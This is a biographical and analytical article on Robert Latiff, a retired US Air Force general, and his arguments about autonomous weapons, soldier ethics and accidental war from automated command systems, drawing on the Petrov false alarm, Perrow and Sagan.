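# Robert Latiff on future war, autonomous weapons and escalation

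## Latiff's career and his turn to weapons ethics, 1974 to 2014

Robert H. Latiff is a retired major general of the United States Air Force. He served for three decades, spent much of that time developing weapons and surveillance systems, and then took up the ethics of such technology. He is an adjunct professor at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana and has written two books for general readers, *Future War* (2017) and *Future Peace* (2022). Throughout this work, he argues that armed forces should not let a machine decide to kill a human being. He also warns that when armed forces depend on fast, automated and closely networked systems, countries become more likely to slide into a war that none of their leaders wanted.

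### Nuclear weapons, warning systems and satellites

Latiff earned all his degrees at Notre Dame: a bachelor's in physics in 1971, then a master's and, in 1974, a doctorate in materials science. He went there through the Reserve Officers' Training Corps and entered the Army in June 1974. His official Air Force biography, *Major General Robert H. Latiff* (2006), lists his postings. Within months he was at the Army's Nuclear Weapons School in Alabama. In West Germany he led an infantry platoon for a year and then, between 1976 and 1978, served in ordnance units and commanded a "Special Weapons" detachment. This is evidently the tactical nuclear weapons unit mentioned in later accounts of his career, including the Reilly Center's *Robert Latiff*. Tactical nuclear weapons are shorter-range weapons meant for use against enemy forces on or near a battlefield.

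After two years of teaching engineering at the military academy at West Point, Latiff transferred in 1980 to the Air Force, where he mostly managed technology programs. In the mid-1980s he worked on the headquarters staff that handled the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. From 1996 to 1999 he directed the program for Joint STARS, an aircraft whose radar tracks vehicles on the ground.

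The posting closest to Latiff's later subject was Cheyenne Mountain, a command center inside a mountain in Colorado. Its staff watched for missile and air attacks on North America for NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, and warned other American commanders of missile launches and events in space. Their main task, officially called "integrated tactical warning and attack assessment," was to detect a possible attack, work out whether it was real and how large, and tell the leaders who would have to respond. Officers had to make that judgment in minutes and depended heavily on sensors and software to do it. Latiff first worked on the complex as an engineer, joining the program to upgrade its systems in 1993. He became the program's director of test operations and later ran the program office for the whole complex. He commanded the operations center from June 1999 to September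 2000.

Latiff's last posts before retirement were at the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates American spy satellites. He was first its director of advanced systems and technology and then, from late 2003, its deputy director for system engineering. He retired on November 1, 2006, and became chief technology officer of the space and geospatial intelligence business at Science Applications International Corporation, a defense contractor.

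### "Nobody ever asked the question"

Latiff traces his unease to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In Tobin Harshaw's interview *Nobody's Ready for the Killer Robot* (2017), he recalled that some of what he saw around that time bothered him a lot, "not the least of which was Abu Ghraib", the prison where American soldiers abused Iraqi detainees. He told Harshaw he did not know that weapons research was unethical, but it troubled him that he had not heard anyone in the military or in industry ask whether they should be doing it. Pressed for examples, he named synthetic biology, whose ultimate implications he said nobody really knows, and some electromagnetic research that concerned "humans and lethality".

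He gave much the same account to the University of Notre Dame for its profile *Researching Ethical Warfare Technology*, saying that the country was still reeling from the attacks of September 11, 2001, that a lot of new weapons development was under way, and that some of it "began to worry me a little bit". He later became much blunter about the Iraq war. In his essay *Technology as a Challenge to Peace*, published in February 2024 in the Spring 2022 issue of the journal *Existenz*, he writes that Iraq posed no credible threat to the United States, and he partly blames the war on a public that let politicians "whip up a war fervor". He adds that Americans were no better off after thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in spending.

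Latiff made all of these statements at least eleven years after he left the service, so they are better evidence of his later views than of his views in 2003. He served for more than three years after the invasion and then took a job in the defense industry. His doubts seem to have grown slowly, and he acted on them only once he had begun teaching and consulting and had some time.

### The Notre Dame course

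Latiff then called the Reilly Center for Science, Technology, and Values at Notre Dame, his old university. He told the staff what worried him, and ended up helping to build a course and then teaching parts of it. The Reilly Center (2014) dates his proposal to 2010 and credits its director at the time, Gerald McKenny, with giving him a place there. By the spring of 2014, Latiff was co-teaching the undergraduate philosophy course, "The Ethics of Emerging Weapons Technologies", for the third time, with Charles Pence, a doctoral candidate in the history and philosophy of science.

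Students read philosophy, history and policy from antiquity to the present, alongside material on drones, cyberwarfare, robotics, data mining, and the enhancement of soldiers with drugs or prostheses. Many had never had contact with the military, though others were training to be officers. Latiff told Harshaw that the newer weapons "kind of blew their minds" and that many students first responded that the country had to build them. They backed away from that view when he asked them to think about the ethics. This is a teacher's impression, but it matches his complaint that, in his experience, people in the research world were never asked to do the same.

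Latiff has said the course was unique when it began, and the university describes it as more or less the first of its kind. Notre Dame featured it in a television spot in November 2013, and *The New York Times* profiled Latiff in February 2014. A research initiative on emerging security technologies grew around the course at the Reilly Center, and Latiff later based *Future War* on the course material.

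### Just war theory and the human in the loop

The course assessed each technology under the law of armed conflict and just war theory, the tradition of moral argument about war that goes back to the Christian thinkers Augustine and Thomas Aquinas.

*Jus ad bellum* concerns whether going to war is justified. The usual conditions are a decision by a legitimate authority, a just cause such as self-defense, a right intention, force proportionate to the cause, and no remaining peaceful alternatives. Latiff's claim that Iraq posed no credible threat in 2003 is a *jus ad bellum* argument that the invasion lacked a just cause.

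*Jus in bello* concerns how a war may be fought, regardless of who started it or why. It requires soldiers to spare civilians and prisoners and to avoid needless suffering. The abuse at Abu Ghraib violated it, and would have done so even if the invasion had been fully justified. An army can also follow these rules in a war that should never have begun. *Military Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, therefore treats judgments about how a war is fought as independent of judgments about whether it should be fought.

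Latiff uses the distinction to sort his books, with *Future War* mostly about *jus in bello* and *Future Peace* mostly about *jus ad bellum*. When Harshaw asked him which technologies raise the biggest questions in the just war tradition, he named artificial intelligence and autonomy, largely "because humans are not involved", and asked whether the one doing the killing has right intention. Writers on just war usually list right intention as a condition on the decision to go to war, but Latiff applies it to the individual act of killing. This makes the condition awkward for machines, because it is hard to see what a weapon's intention would be.

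Military writers describe the degree of human involvement by where a person stands relative to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking.

- With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. A drone whose crew has to fire every missile works this way.
- With a human *on the loop*, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Some warships carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor stands ready to switch them off.
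- With the human *out of the loop*, no person takes part in the decision.

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks human targets without a further human decision. A human "on the loop" may still supervise it with a stop button, but this safeguard depends on the person having enough time to notice a mistake and act. If the weapon works in fractions of a second, the supervisor may in practice be out of the loop.

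### The National Academies report of 2014

While Latiff was starting his course, the Pentagon's research agency was developing similar concerns. In 2010 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, or DARPA, asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, for a way to think through the ethical, legal and societal issues raised by military research. *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014) was the resulting report. DARPA paid for the study partly for practical reasons, as some of its programs had run into trouble over privacy in the previous decade. The study committee also recalled the Policy Analysis Market, a DARPA project to forecast political events by letting people trade on them. Critics objected that it might give someone a financial reason to commit terrorism, and DARPA canceled it before anyone had properly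 explored the method.

Latiff was one of eighteen committee members. The co-chairs were William Ballhaus, a retired head of the Aerospace Corporation, and Jean-Lou Chameau of the California Institute of Technology, and the others included bioethicists, lawyers, engineers and another retired general. They wrote a consensus report, so no single sentence can be attributed to Latiff alone, but it addresses the gap he had complained about. The committee noted that the Defense Department already required lawyers to check whether a weapon complied with the law of armed conflict, but only when the weapon was close to procurement. No equivalent rule covered research in general, so the department could spend years and money developing a weapon before anyone had to raise a question.

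The title refers to technologies that, unlike nuclear weapons, advance quickly and are cheap enough for poorer states, armed groups and even individuals to use. The committee treated information technology, synthetic biology and neuroscience as the underlying sciences, and robotics, human enhancement, cyber weapons and nonlethal weapons as their applications. It assumed from the start that defending the country is morally sound and that people in military research want to behave ethically. It wrote the report to advise program managers, not to argue against weapons research.

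At its center is a list of questions, sorted by the people whom a technology might affect and by themes that cut across those groups. The committee meant the list to work for any project. For a proposed autonomous weapon, some of the questions would come out roughly like this:

- Would Americans call it unethical if an adversary used the same weapon against them? How soon could an adversary build one, and what could it do with one if it ignored the law?
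- Would American restraint lead other countries to hold back too?
- Can the weapon tell combatants from civilians?
- If the decision to use force moves down the ranks, who answers for it? Does anyone in those ranks become less likely to object to an unethical use?
- Would allies still be willing to fight alongside the United States?
- Does the technology give nonhuman systems an unacceptable degree of control over combat?

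In its questions about adversaries, the committee argued that successfully using a new weapon does more to convince other governments of its value than any study could. American drones in Afghanistan and Iraq had convinced others in this way, and dozens of countries were developing their own. The committee also warned that developers under pressure to deliver a new capability may settle for a first version that is less safe, reliable or controllable than a later one would be.

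The committee left the ethical questions for policy makers to answer and made recommendations about who should raise them and when. According to the National Academies' summary, four of the five recommendations are for agencies that fund research. Senior leaders should declare publicly that they care about these issues and name someone accountable for them. Agencies should screen every proposal, including classified ones, look harder at the few that raise serious concerns, keep monitoring projects as they develop, consult the public where that would help, and periodically review the whole procedure. They should also cultivate outside experts and train their program managers to recognize ethical problems. The fifth recommendation is for universities and other research institutions, which should help their own scientists address these issues.

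An agency with a troubling project could drop it, slow it down, change it, or continue it while funding research into its effects. The committee expected most proposals to raise no significant issue, and it wanted the process to have a "light footprint" because large organizations tend to turn good intentions into checklists.

The committee acknowledged that ethical problems are very hard to foresee at the start of a project, which is why it emphasized monitoring. It also said that secrecy limits who can object, and that methods built for open civilian research would probably work less well on classified work. That is a serious limit, given how much weapons research is secret. The recommendations were not binding, and the committee addressed them to "interested" agencies, meaning those that already wanted to deal with the matter.

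DARPA did take up at least part of the idea. DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) describes three programs in which medical, scientific, legal and ethical experts advised managers throughout the work. One of them was Safe Genes, a program on controlling gene editing. In those programs, somebody was asking the question that Latiff said he never heard. However, DARPA chose these examples and wrote the account itself, and the account does not show whether such advice has ever stopped a weapon.

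Latiff has also chaired the Academies' National Materials and Manufacturing Board and served on their Air Force Studies Board. The Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study's *Robert Latiff* lists two more Academies bodies on which he has served, the Intelligence Community Studies Board and the Committee on International Security and Arms Control. These bodies advise officials, but by the time the 2014 report came out, Latiff had also begun to address the public directly. In 2013 he wrote a *Wall Street Journal* article about robot armies with Patrick McCloskey, a member of the Reilly Center's advisory board.

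## Machines that decide to kill, and the soldiers beside them, 2013 to 2017

When Latiff and McCloskey published *With Drone Warfare, America Approaches The Robo-Rubicon* in the *Wall Street Journal* on March 15, 2013, a human crew still had to fire every missile from an American drone. They expected American and European forces to adopt far more sophisticated robots over the next two to three decades, and they argued that human control over killing would shrink to a formality.

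### Why human control would shrink

The forecast starts with the cost of military personnel. The Reserve Forces Policy Board, a Pentagon advisory body, had recently found that it consumed half the defense budget. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank, had calculated that it would consume the entire budget by 2039 if it kept growing at the same rate and defense spending rose only with inflation. Latiff and McCloskey wrote that many robotic units cost a tenth as much as fielding a human soldier. They concluded that budget cuts made robotic autonomy "almost fiscally inevitable".

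The 2039 figure shows that the trend could not continue, but Congress could have stopped it in other ways, such as cutting benefits or troop numbers. Cheap robots also need not choose their own targets. McCloskey (2020) compares the costs of crewed and uncrewed aircraft in *Closer to the Robo-Rubicon*, a follow-up published in the *Dakota Digital Review*. Parts of it seem to date from 2016, since he refers to Ashton Carter as the serving defense secretary. He puts the price of an F-35 fighter at about $100 million, plus $6 million a year to train a pilot, and the price of a Reaper drone at about $14 million. The Air Force could buy seven Reapers for the price of one F-35, but a Reaper is slow and cannot do a fighter's job against good air defenses. The Air Force saves this money by taking the pilot out of the aircraft, and a human still makes the decision to kill.

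Speed is a better argument for autonomy. Latiff and McCloskey wrote that the human mind cannot keep up with data that computers process almost instantly, so the next generation of weapons would push soldiers out of the loop. McCloskey later gave the example of a drone swarm. DARPA was exploring an aircraft carrier in the sky that would launch waves of drones in constant communication with one another, and he asked how operators could make the kill decisions for dozens of them at once. A single operator who received thirty requests to fire in one minute would have an average of two seconds for each.

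The last step concerns radio links. The United States controlled the air over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, which, McCloskey notes, left time for layers of legal and military authority to confer before a strike. Iran, North Korea or China could contest that control. Operators would then struggle to communicate with distant weapons, and the 2013 article concludes that such weapons would be "impossible to protect unless they are made autonomous". This goes too far, because a drone that loses its link could evade missiles and fly home on its own without permission to kill. Broken links lead to lethal autonomy only if commanders insist on continuing the attack, which they might do in a losing battle.

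Latiff and McCloskey expected these pressures together to leave "no more than a veneer of human control". *The Three Laws*, a post on the blog The Glittering Eye, quoted the passage the same day, and one reader found the prediction far-fetched. He pointed out that robot ground vehicles could barely follow a set route without crashing, and that a fighting robot would also have to tell friends, enemies and civilians apart and adapt its tactics. His view of the technology was reasonable in 2013, but it casts more doubt on how soon humans would lose control than on whether they would.

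### The moral Rubicon

In January of 49 BC, Julius Caesar led a legion across the Rubicon, a river in Italy, against Roman law. Civil war became unavoidable, and "crossing the Rubicon" came to mean passing a point of no return. For Latiff and McCloskey, that point is full lethal autonomy. Their moral argument, as McCloskey later filled it out, goes roughly like this:

1. Taking a human life is the most serious moral act there is.
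2. A machine can follow rules, but it has no moral agency and cannot make a moral decision.
3. People who let a machine decide to kill therefore treat the killing as something that needs no moral judgment, and the victim as a thing.
4. The Geneva Conventions rest on the recognition that even enemies are persons, so this practice destroys the basis of the laws of war.

The third step in the 2013 article is that when robots rule warfare, "humans retain less intrinsic worth than a toaster", which at least has spare parts. The article acknowledged that robots would extend the reach of armed forces and keep soldiers out of danger, and added, with some sarcasm, that politicians would appreciate having fewer antiwar protests. The passages that readers quoted at the time did not propose a treaty. According to the Reilly Center, the article called for a debate among military leaders, think tanks,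 politicians and the public about research on these weapons and their use.

The river image doesn't fit the forecast well, because a river has one visible crossing. In the forecast, soldiers move gradually from in the loop to on the loop to out of it, and an armed force could reach that last stage without anyone deciding to remove them. Latiff seems to have recognized this by December 2017, when he told Harshaw that "autonomy is going to sneak up on us".

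McCloskey accepts some weapons that already fire automatically, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, and the American Phalanx gun, which protects ships and bases from incoming fire. He describes both as fully autonomous and says they would also fire at an approaching jet with a pilot inside. He considers them acceptable because they are defensive, because humans cannot react fast enough to do the job, and because people have a right to defend themselves. He thinks a weapon that seeks out people to kill is different.

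The distinction is sensible in practice, since a gun that fires at incoming rockets rarely kills anyone, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument from human worth. The pilot of that jet would die because of a calculation, just like the victim of a hunting robot. Self-defense may justify killing the pilot, but it does not explain why a machine may decide to do it. If the reason is that humans are too slow, it will also apply to offensive weapons once an enemy's weapons are fast enough. McCloskey could avoid the problem by accepting only systems that fire at objects with nobody inside, but then he would have to reject one of the uses he allows.

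### Arkin's law-abiding robot

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known defender of the opposite view. He argues that soldiers commit crimes when they are frightened, exhausted, angry or seeking revenge. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it has reliably identified who is in front of it, and engineers can write the laws of war into its software as limits on what it may do. Arkin thinks robots could eventually obey the law better than human soldiers do, though not perfectly.

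Abu Ghraib, which had troubled Latiff so much, supports Arkin on this point, because the guards who abused prisoners there had the moral agency that a robot lacks and it did not stop them. In *The Future of War*, Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) discussed at length the arguments for and against weapons like Arkin's, which make decisions within an ethical code, and asked whether they would make warfare more ethical.

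McCloskey gives Arkin two answers. The practical one is that an enemy could fool the robot, for instance by putting masks on children to confuse its facial recognition. A reader of The Glittering Eye had raised a similar doubt in 2013, predicting that robots would always be better at killing than at understanding human behavior such as surrender. These are engineering problems, and Arkin could reply that frightened soldiers also misread children and people trying to surrender.

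McCloskey's main answer is that the effort is "beside the point", because a robot's actions come from programming and are not moral, however well it behaves. This is probably true of any machine Arkin had in mind. But Arkin's claim is about how many people would die unlawfully, which McCloskey's reply does not address. If robots did kill fewer civilians, anyone who rejected them on principle would have to accept the extra deaths, and McCloskey never says whether he would.

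In a lecture reported in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity as militaries expand*, Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, described a little girl he had encountered in war. She was acting as a lookout for enemy fighters, which can make a person a lawful target at any age. The law allowed his team to shoot her, but every soldier present could see that it would be wrong, and they did not. Scharre said that a robot programmed to comply with the rules of war would have shot her.

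Arkin's answer is that the law permitted the soldiers to shoot but did not require it, so a programmer could add a stricter rule that the robot must never fire at children. Scharre would reply that nobody can write down all such rules ahead of time. Someone would have to foresee the girl before the robot met her, which the soldiers did not have to do. How much this matters depends on how often unforeseen cases arise in war and how often frightened soldiers get ordinary cases wrong.

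McCloskey also writes that a machine has only instrumental value, and that nobody holds a memorial service for a broken lawnmower. He concludes that once machines are allowed to kill people, people too can have only instrumental value, and rulers may use or discard democracy and human rights as they see fit.

That does not follow, because a falling rock has no intrinsic worth either, and that has no bearing on the worth of the person it hits. Treating people as worthless does not make them worthless, as McCloskey's own history of the United States shows. American law allowed slavery and then racial discrimination for generations, and the people who fought both appealed to a human worth that the law had failed to respect but not removed.

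A narrower claim can still be made, that commanders who release such a weapon arrange for people to die without anyone having considered whether those particular people should. That could be a serious wrong even if human worth remains intact, and the commanders would be the ones who commit it. Scharre makes the related point that an autonomous weapon is no more a legal agent than a rifle is. An artilleryman who shells a spot on a map does not consider each victim either, so defenders of this claim need to explain how robots differ. The most likely answer is that the artilleryman has a particular target in mind when he fires, while the robot may choose its target hours later, in circumstances its commander never imagined.

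By 2017 Latiff was relying more on a practical objection. He told Harshaw that he was "very much against lethal autonomy", though he rejected an outright ban, and said that nobody in the field could show that people can trust these systems to do what they should. He also used the argument from moral agency in the interview. Better testing could in principle answer the practical objection but not the moral one, so it matters which he regards as decisive.

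### *Future War* and the pull of technology

Latiff wrote *Future War* in 2015 and 2016, and Knopf published it in September 2017. In the opening scene, which Knopf Doubleday reproduces in its publicity for the book, malware makes the turbines of several East Coast power plants spin until they tear themselves apart. A private plane full of explosives then hits a fueled rocket at Cape Canaveral, and commandos from no identifiable army attack American and allied interests abroad. None of these attacks requires a robot that chooses whom to kill, and the book covers much more than the 2013 article.

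Latiff organizes part of his survey around the "third offset", the Pentagon's plan at the time for staying ahead of Russia and China. The first offset was nuclear weapons, and the second included precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft. The third would depend on information technology, autonomous systems, robotics, cyber techniques, nonlethal weapons and "high-speed weapons", according to a passage quoted in *From Future War to Future Peace* (Lucas, 2024). Lucas, a philosopher at the US Naval Academy, says Latiff's book also describes possible biological weapons, satellites that attack other satellites, and soldiers whose bodies have been changed by drugs or other means. Kirkus Reviews' *Future War* mentions another of Latiff's examples, a drone that decides within milliseconds whether a possible target is a threat to eliminate.

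Latiff generally sees technology as seductive and even addictive, an idea that Booklist's reviewer and Publishers Weekly's *Future War* (2017) both picked out. By "seductive" he means that people adopt a new device for what it promises before they think about what could go wrong. In the book he complains that we are "seemingly with reckless abandon, rushing to incorporate computers, robotics, artificial intelligence" into more and more of life. Al Jundi's *Future War*, a later summary, says that he offers nuclear weapons as an earlier case of this habit and expects artificial intelligence to follow the same pattern.

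In *Policy on Advanced Weapons Technologies*, a paper for a 2018 talk at Southern Methodist University, Latiff explained why the habit is hard to break. He wrote that other countries copy American weapons, often improve on them, and sometimes use them against the United States, which then has to invest more to stay ahead. Latiff, a retired weapons developer, had not turned against weapons and did not want to stop this cycle. He said that deliberately slowing innovation would be "ridiculous", but he wanted developers to look for the dangers as they went along.

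Military reviewers preferred the discussion of ethics in Latiff's *Future War* to its practical advice. Sean Thompson, an Air Force captain, wrote in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* that the first chapter was a "wonderful primer" on the third offset, and he was surprised to find such an informed discussion of just war theory. He also noted that the book does not discuss how, where or with what weapons future wars will be fought, although its subtitle includes the word "preparing". He thought the last two chapters, in which Latiff blames politicians, the media and the military for the public's ignorance about war, "border on diatribe".

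Walker Mills, a Marine officer, praised Latiff in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Future War* for avoiding two common mistakes in such books: claiming that one weapon will dominate war, and announcing that the end is near. But he found the first two chapters rushed, and he called Latiff strong on ideals and weak on policy, with a long list of proposals and no plan for paying for them. Mills also disputed Latiff's claim that technology has weakened the advanced countries' monopoly on the tools of war. He agreed that this was true of hobby drones and homemade bombs, but not of fighter aircraft, where the gap between countries had grown. The war in Ukraine has since supported Latiff's side of this dispute because, as Lucas points out, new technologies have helped the Ukrainians resist a much larger and better-equipped invader.

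Mills complains that Latiff failed to cover hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. This seems mistaken or at least overstated, because Thompson lists "long-range hypersonic vehicles" among the weapons in the book, and the passage Lucas quotes includes high-speed weapons. Mills may have meant that Latiff gave hypersonic weapons too little space.

### Courage, guilt and refusal

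Latiff devotes a chapter to the soldiers who will fight alongside these machines. The book's fictional scenes include a young soldier who has to take orders from a robot squad leader and another who injects a drug to forget disturbing moments of combat. Publishers Weekly reports that he expects future soldiers to be stronger, faster and smarter than civilians, to do much of their fighting by remote control, and to live apart from the society they defend. He worries about how this would affect their ability to act as moral agents.

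Distance affects courage first, because a soldier who fights from a control room takes little physical risk. According to Thompson, Latiff worries that soldiers may behave less ethically without the fear of death to restrain them, and that their leaders may be more willing to start wars. Arkin claims almost the opposite about fear, expecting robots to behave better because they have none. Both could be right, since fear makes a soldier at a checkpoint shoot too early, but the prospect of losing people also makes an army hesitate to attack.

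In a December 2017 radio interview with Wood and Schwab, *How will technology change war?* (2017), Latiff said that at a distance the enemy "becomes nothing more than an icon on a screen". A sensor can report where enemy soldiers are and how many weapons they have, but not their state of mind. A soldier on the ground may be able to see that the enemy is about to give up, and so may decide not to press the attack.

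Distance may make killing easier for some people, but it does not reliably suppress their conscience. Molly Wood, the interviewer, pointed out that many drone crew members suffer from post-traumatic stress, and Latiff agreed. They would hardly react that way if they felt they were only removing icons. A drone's camera may also show its crew more of a victim's life and death than a bomber pilot ever sees. Rebera and Wood (2025) cited the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine as evidence that the traditional virtues of the soldier still guide decisions in war, and argued that armies should keep teaching them.

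Drugs might do that more directly. Latiff told Wood and Schwab that he had talked to some of the defense researchers who study the brain, and that much of their work was very good, including artificial limbs that patients control with their minds. He feared that "anything you can read you can write", so that a technology for reading thoughts might also change them. He said that people had discussed giving soldiers drugs on the battlefield to make them forget, and that one could "pretty much do that now". This overstated what the drugs could do. Researchers had tested propranolol, a blood-pressure drug, to weaken the emotional force of traumatic memories, with mixed results, and it does not erase them.

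If such a drug existed, it would pose a dilemma. An army that sends people into combat owes them treatment for the harm it causes, and few people would deny a veteran relief from nightmares. But guilt also helps soldiers recognize that they have done something wrong. Kirkus Reviews notes that Latiff asks whether deleting a memory violates the soldier's personal integrity. Deleting it could also harm other people, because a soldier who has forgotten a massacre cannot report it or testify about it, and may go back to fight without having learned from it. "A soldier without guilt", Latiff said in the interview, "is really kind of scary." It also matters who decides and when, since a veteran who chooses the drug after leaving the service is in a very different position from a soldier whose commander hands it out between missions.

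Moral judgment needs practice, so soldiers who have always left hard choices to machines may choose badly when a machine fails. Latiff also wrote about the changing soldier in a *New York Times* op-ed. Discussing that piece, MercatorNet's *Can we trust killer robots and drones to act ethically in future* raised the question of whether modern soldiers will have the "moral capital" for difficult split-second decisions.

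Soldiers have a duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order, but a robot squad leader could make that duty harder to carry out. A soldier who doubts a sergeant's order can ask for the reason, argue, or appeal to the sergeant's conscience. In a 2019 talk reported by Martini in *Artificial Intelligence and Military Engagement*, Latiff said that AI systems cannot explain their decisions. The soldier could not tell whether a robot's strange order came from better information or from a fault. If he refused and the machine turned out to be right, his friends might die, so he would probably obey. A drug or implant that made him calmer or more aggressive could weaken his resistance further.

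Latiff presents the robot squad leader as fiction, and he does not show that any army planned to build one. A more realistic case is a human officer who passes on an order that software recommended. The soldier can still question a person, but the officer may not know the reasons for the order either.

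## How technology could lead to war: Future Peace and its critics, 2018 to 2024

Latiff wrote his second book, *Future Peace* (2022), between 2018 and 2020, partly as a fellow of the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study. According to the University of Notre Dame's *New book addresses dangers of technological warfare*, he found that *Future War* left many questions open, particularly about when going to war is justified. In the new book he asked why countries go to war so often and whether technology is part of the reason.

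Latiff also turned from weapons to command and control, meaning the people, networks and procedures through which commanders receive information and give orders. NDIAS's *Future Peace*, a page about his research there, lists among his interests the effects of AI on military command and "the potential for inadvertent war". Armed forces had a use for AI at headquarters because drones and other sensors collect far more images than analysts can look at. But an error there can do more damage than a single drone picking the wrong target, because commanders who wrongly conclude they are under attack may start a war.

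Latiff thinks technology can lead to war by accident or by choice. Forces that depend on fast systems they do not fully understand may misread an event and start a war that no leader wanted. Leaders may also choose a war they would otherwise have avoided because they trust their new weapons or expect to lose few of their own troops. Gregory Reichberg, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, separated these two arguments in *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), one of four critical essays that *Existenz* published with Latiff's reply. The critics mostly accepted the argument about accidents but disagreed over the one about choice.

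### A giant armed nervous system

Latiff calls the American military a "giant armed nervous system", a phrase he took from a 2017 headline in the magazine *Defense One*. He means that its sensors, commanders and weapons are becoming parts of one network. In a passage that Engadget reprinted as *Hitting the Books*, he extends the metaphor, arguing that an armed force surrounded by threats it cannot interpret may overreact to small things, as an anxious person does.

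A war could start with an ambiguous event. Countries constantly probe each other's computer networks, and an intrusion meant to steal data can look like the start of an attack or accidentally break something, such as part of an electric grid. A foreign satellite that comes close to an American one may only be inspecting it. American forces have good reason to be nervous about such events. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that testers had taken control of American weapon systems largely unnoticed.

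Commanders then have to interpret the event through software they do not fully understand. They may have more information than they can absorb, or jamming and cyberattacks may leave them with almost none. In either case, they must act without being able to check their understanding of the event. Patrick Bratton of the US Army War College, another of the four critics, notes in *Accidental Escalation and Future of War and Peace* (2024) that Latiff expects too little information to be the more common problem.

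They also have to act quickly, because a hypersonic missile leaves its target little time to respond. Satellites and networks are fragile, so the side that strikes first gains a large advantage, and waiting becomes dangerous. Bratton quotes Latiff's warning that fast decisions "may crowd out the opportunity for diplomatic efforts or negotiations". When machines pass information directly to other machines, one error can spread through the network before anybody notices.

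Latiff calls the result "a sort of unstable equilibrium", in which one unexpected event could bring on a war. A few quiet years would not prove that the arrangement is safe, because such an event might simply not have happened yet.

Latiff takes his historical comparison, the summer of 1914, from the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig. Railroads and telegraphs let governments deploy huge armies quickly, which pressed each of them to move before its enemies were ready. Many historians think that leaders in Berlin and Vienna knowingly risked a general war, so the example illustrates time pressure better than it illustrates a war nobody chose.

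### The false alarm of 1983

The Cold War provides a closer parallel. Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command center for the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. (Lucas mentions the case in his essay on Latiff but calls him "Demitri".) The computers signaled that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov's job was to inform his superiors, and Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

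Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket flames.

Software had already produced the warning Petrov received. A modern decision-support system, which sorts information or recommends actions while a human gives the order, might have helped if it had processed the satellite data before it reached him. It could have compared the data with radar and marked the warning as doubtful. Programmers could also easily have included the rule that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, once someone had thought of it.

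But the designers had not foreseen that alignment of sun, clouds and satellites, and nobody has data from real nuclear attacks to train a system on. Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, warns in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* that machine-learning systems can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data. She lists false alarms in early-warning systems among the dangers of using AI in nuclear command.

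The officer's job would change too. Petrov had the separate facts in front of him and could see that they did not fit together. An officer who received only a high probability of attack and a recommended response might never learn that the radar was silent. He would have to overrule a conclusion instead of weighing evidence, and he would answer for it if he were wrong. Reichberg wants arms control talks to cover decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons because people who still give the final order may, under severe time pressure, simply rely on the machine's output.

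The Petrov case is a single incident, so it does not prove that people are good at catching such errors. Another officer might have passed the warning on, and the generals above him might then have stopped it. Still, Petrov needed knowledge that the system lacked and a few minutes to use it, and Latiff fears that automation will leave officers with less of both.

Lucas disagrees with Latiff about choice more than any other critic does, but agrees with him that technology could lead to war. He writes that the world survived the nuclear standoff partly because of the common sense of a few individuals like Petrov, that this does not guarantee survival in the future, and that AI and automation increase the risk of accidents and misperceptions.

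### Accidents as a normal event

Bratton thought that Latiff had missed the best theory for his own argument. The sociologist Charles Perrow held in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. Such systems combine two properties:

- *Interactive complexity* means that the parts affect each other in ways that designers did not anticipate and operators cannot recognize at the time.
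- *Tight coupling* means that the parts act on each other so fast that there is no time to stop an error spreading.

A system that is complex or tightly coupled, but not both, is manageable. A university is complex, but its departments can usually sort out a strange failure over a few weeks. Engineers understand fairly well how a dam, which is tightly coupled, can fail. Chernobyl, which Latiff uses as an example, was both complex and tightly coupled. Its operators did not understand what the reactor was doing, and its power surged within seconds.

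The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He used declassified documents to examine accidents that could have led to nuclear escalation during Cold War crises, including the Cuban Missile Crisis. If Sagan and Perrow are right, Latiff has a stronger case than he makes. Linking more sensors and weapons adds interactions that nobody planned, and automating the responses tightens the coupling. More reliable components would then only partly reduce the danger, because it comes from how the components interact.

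An optimist could instead read the historical record as evidence that the safeguards worked, since none of Sagan's near misses led to nuclear war. There have been too few nuclear crises to settle the matter. In his reply, Latiff agreed that Sagan's book was very relevant and said he had not known it when he wrote his own. However, he discussed it only as an argument that the spread of nuclear weapons makes conflict more likely, and did not address tight coupling.

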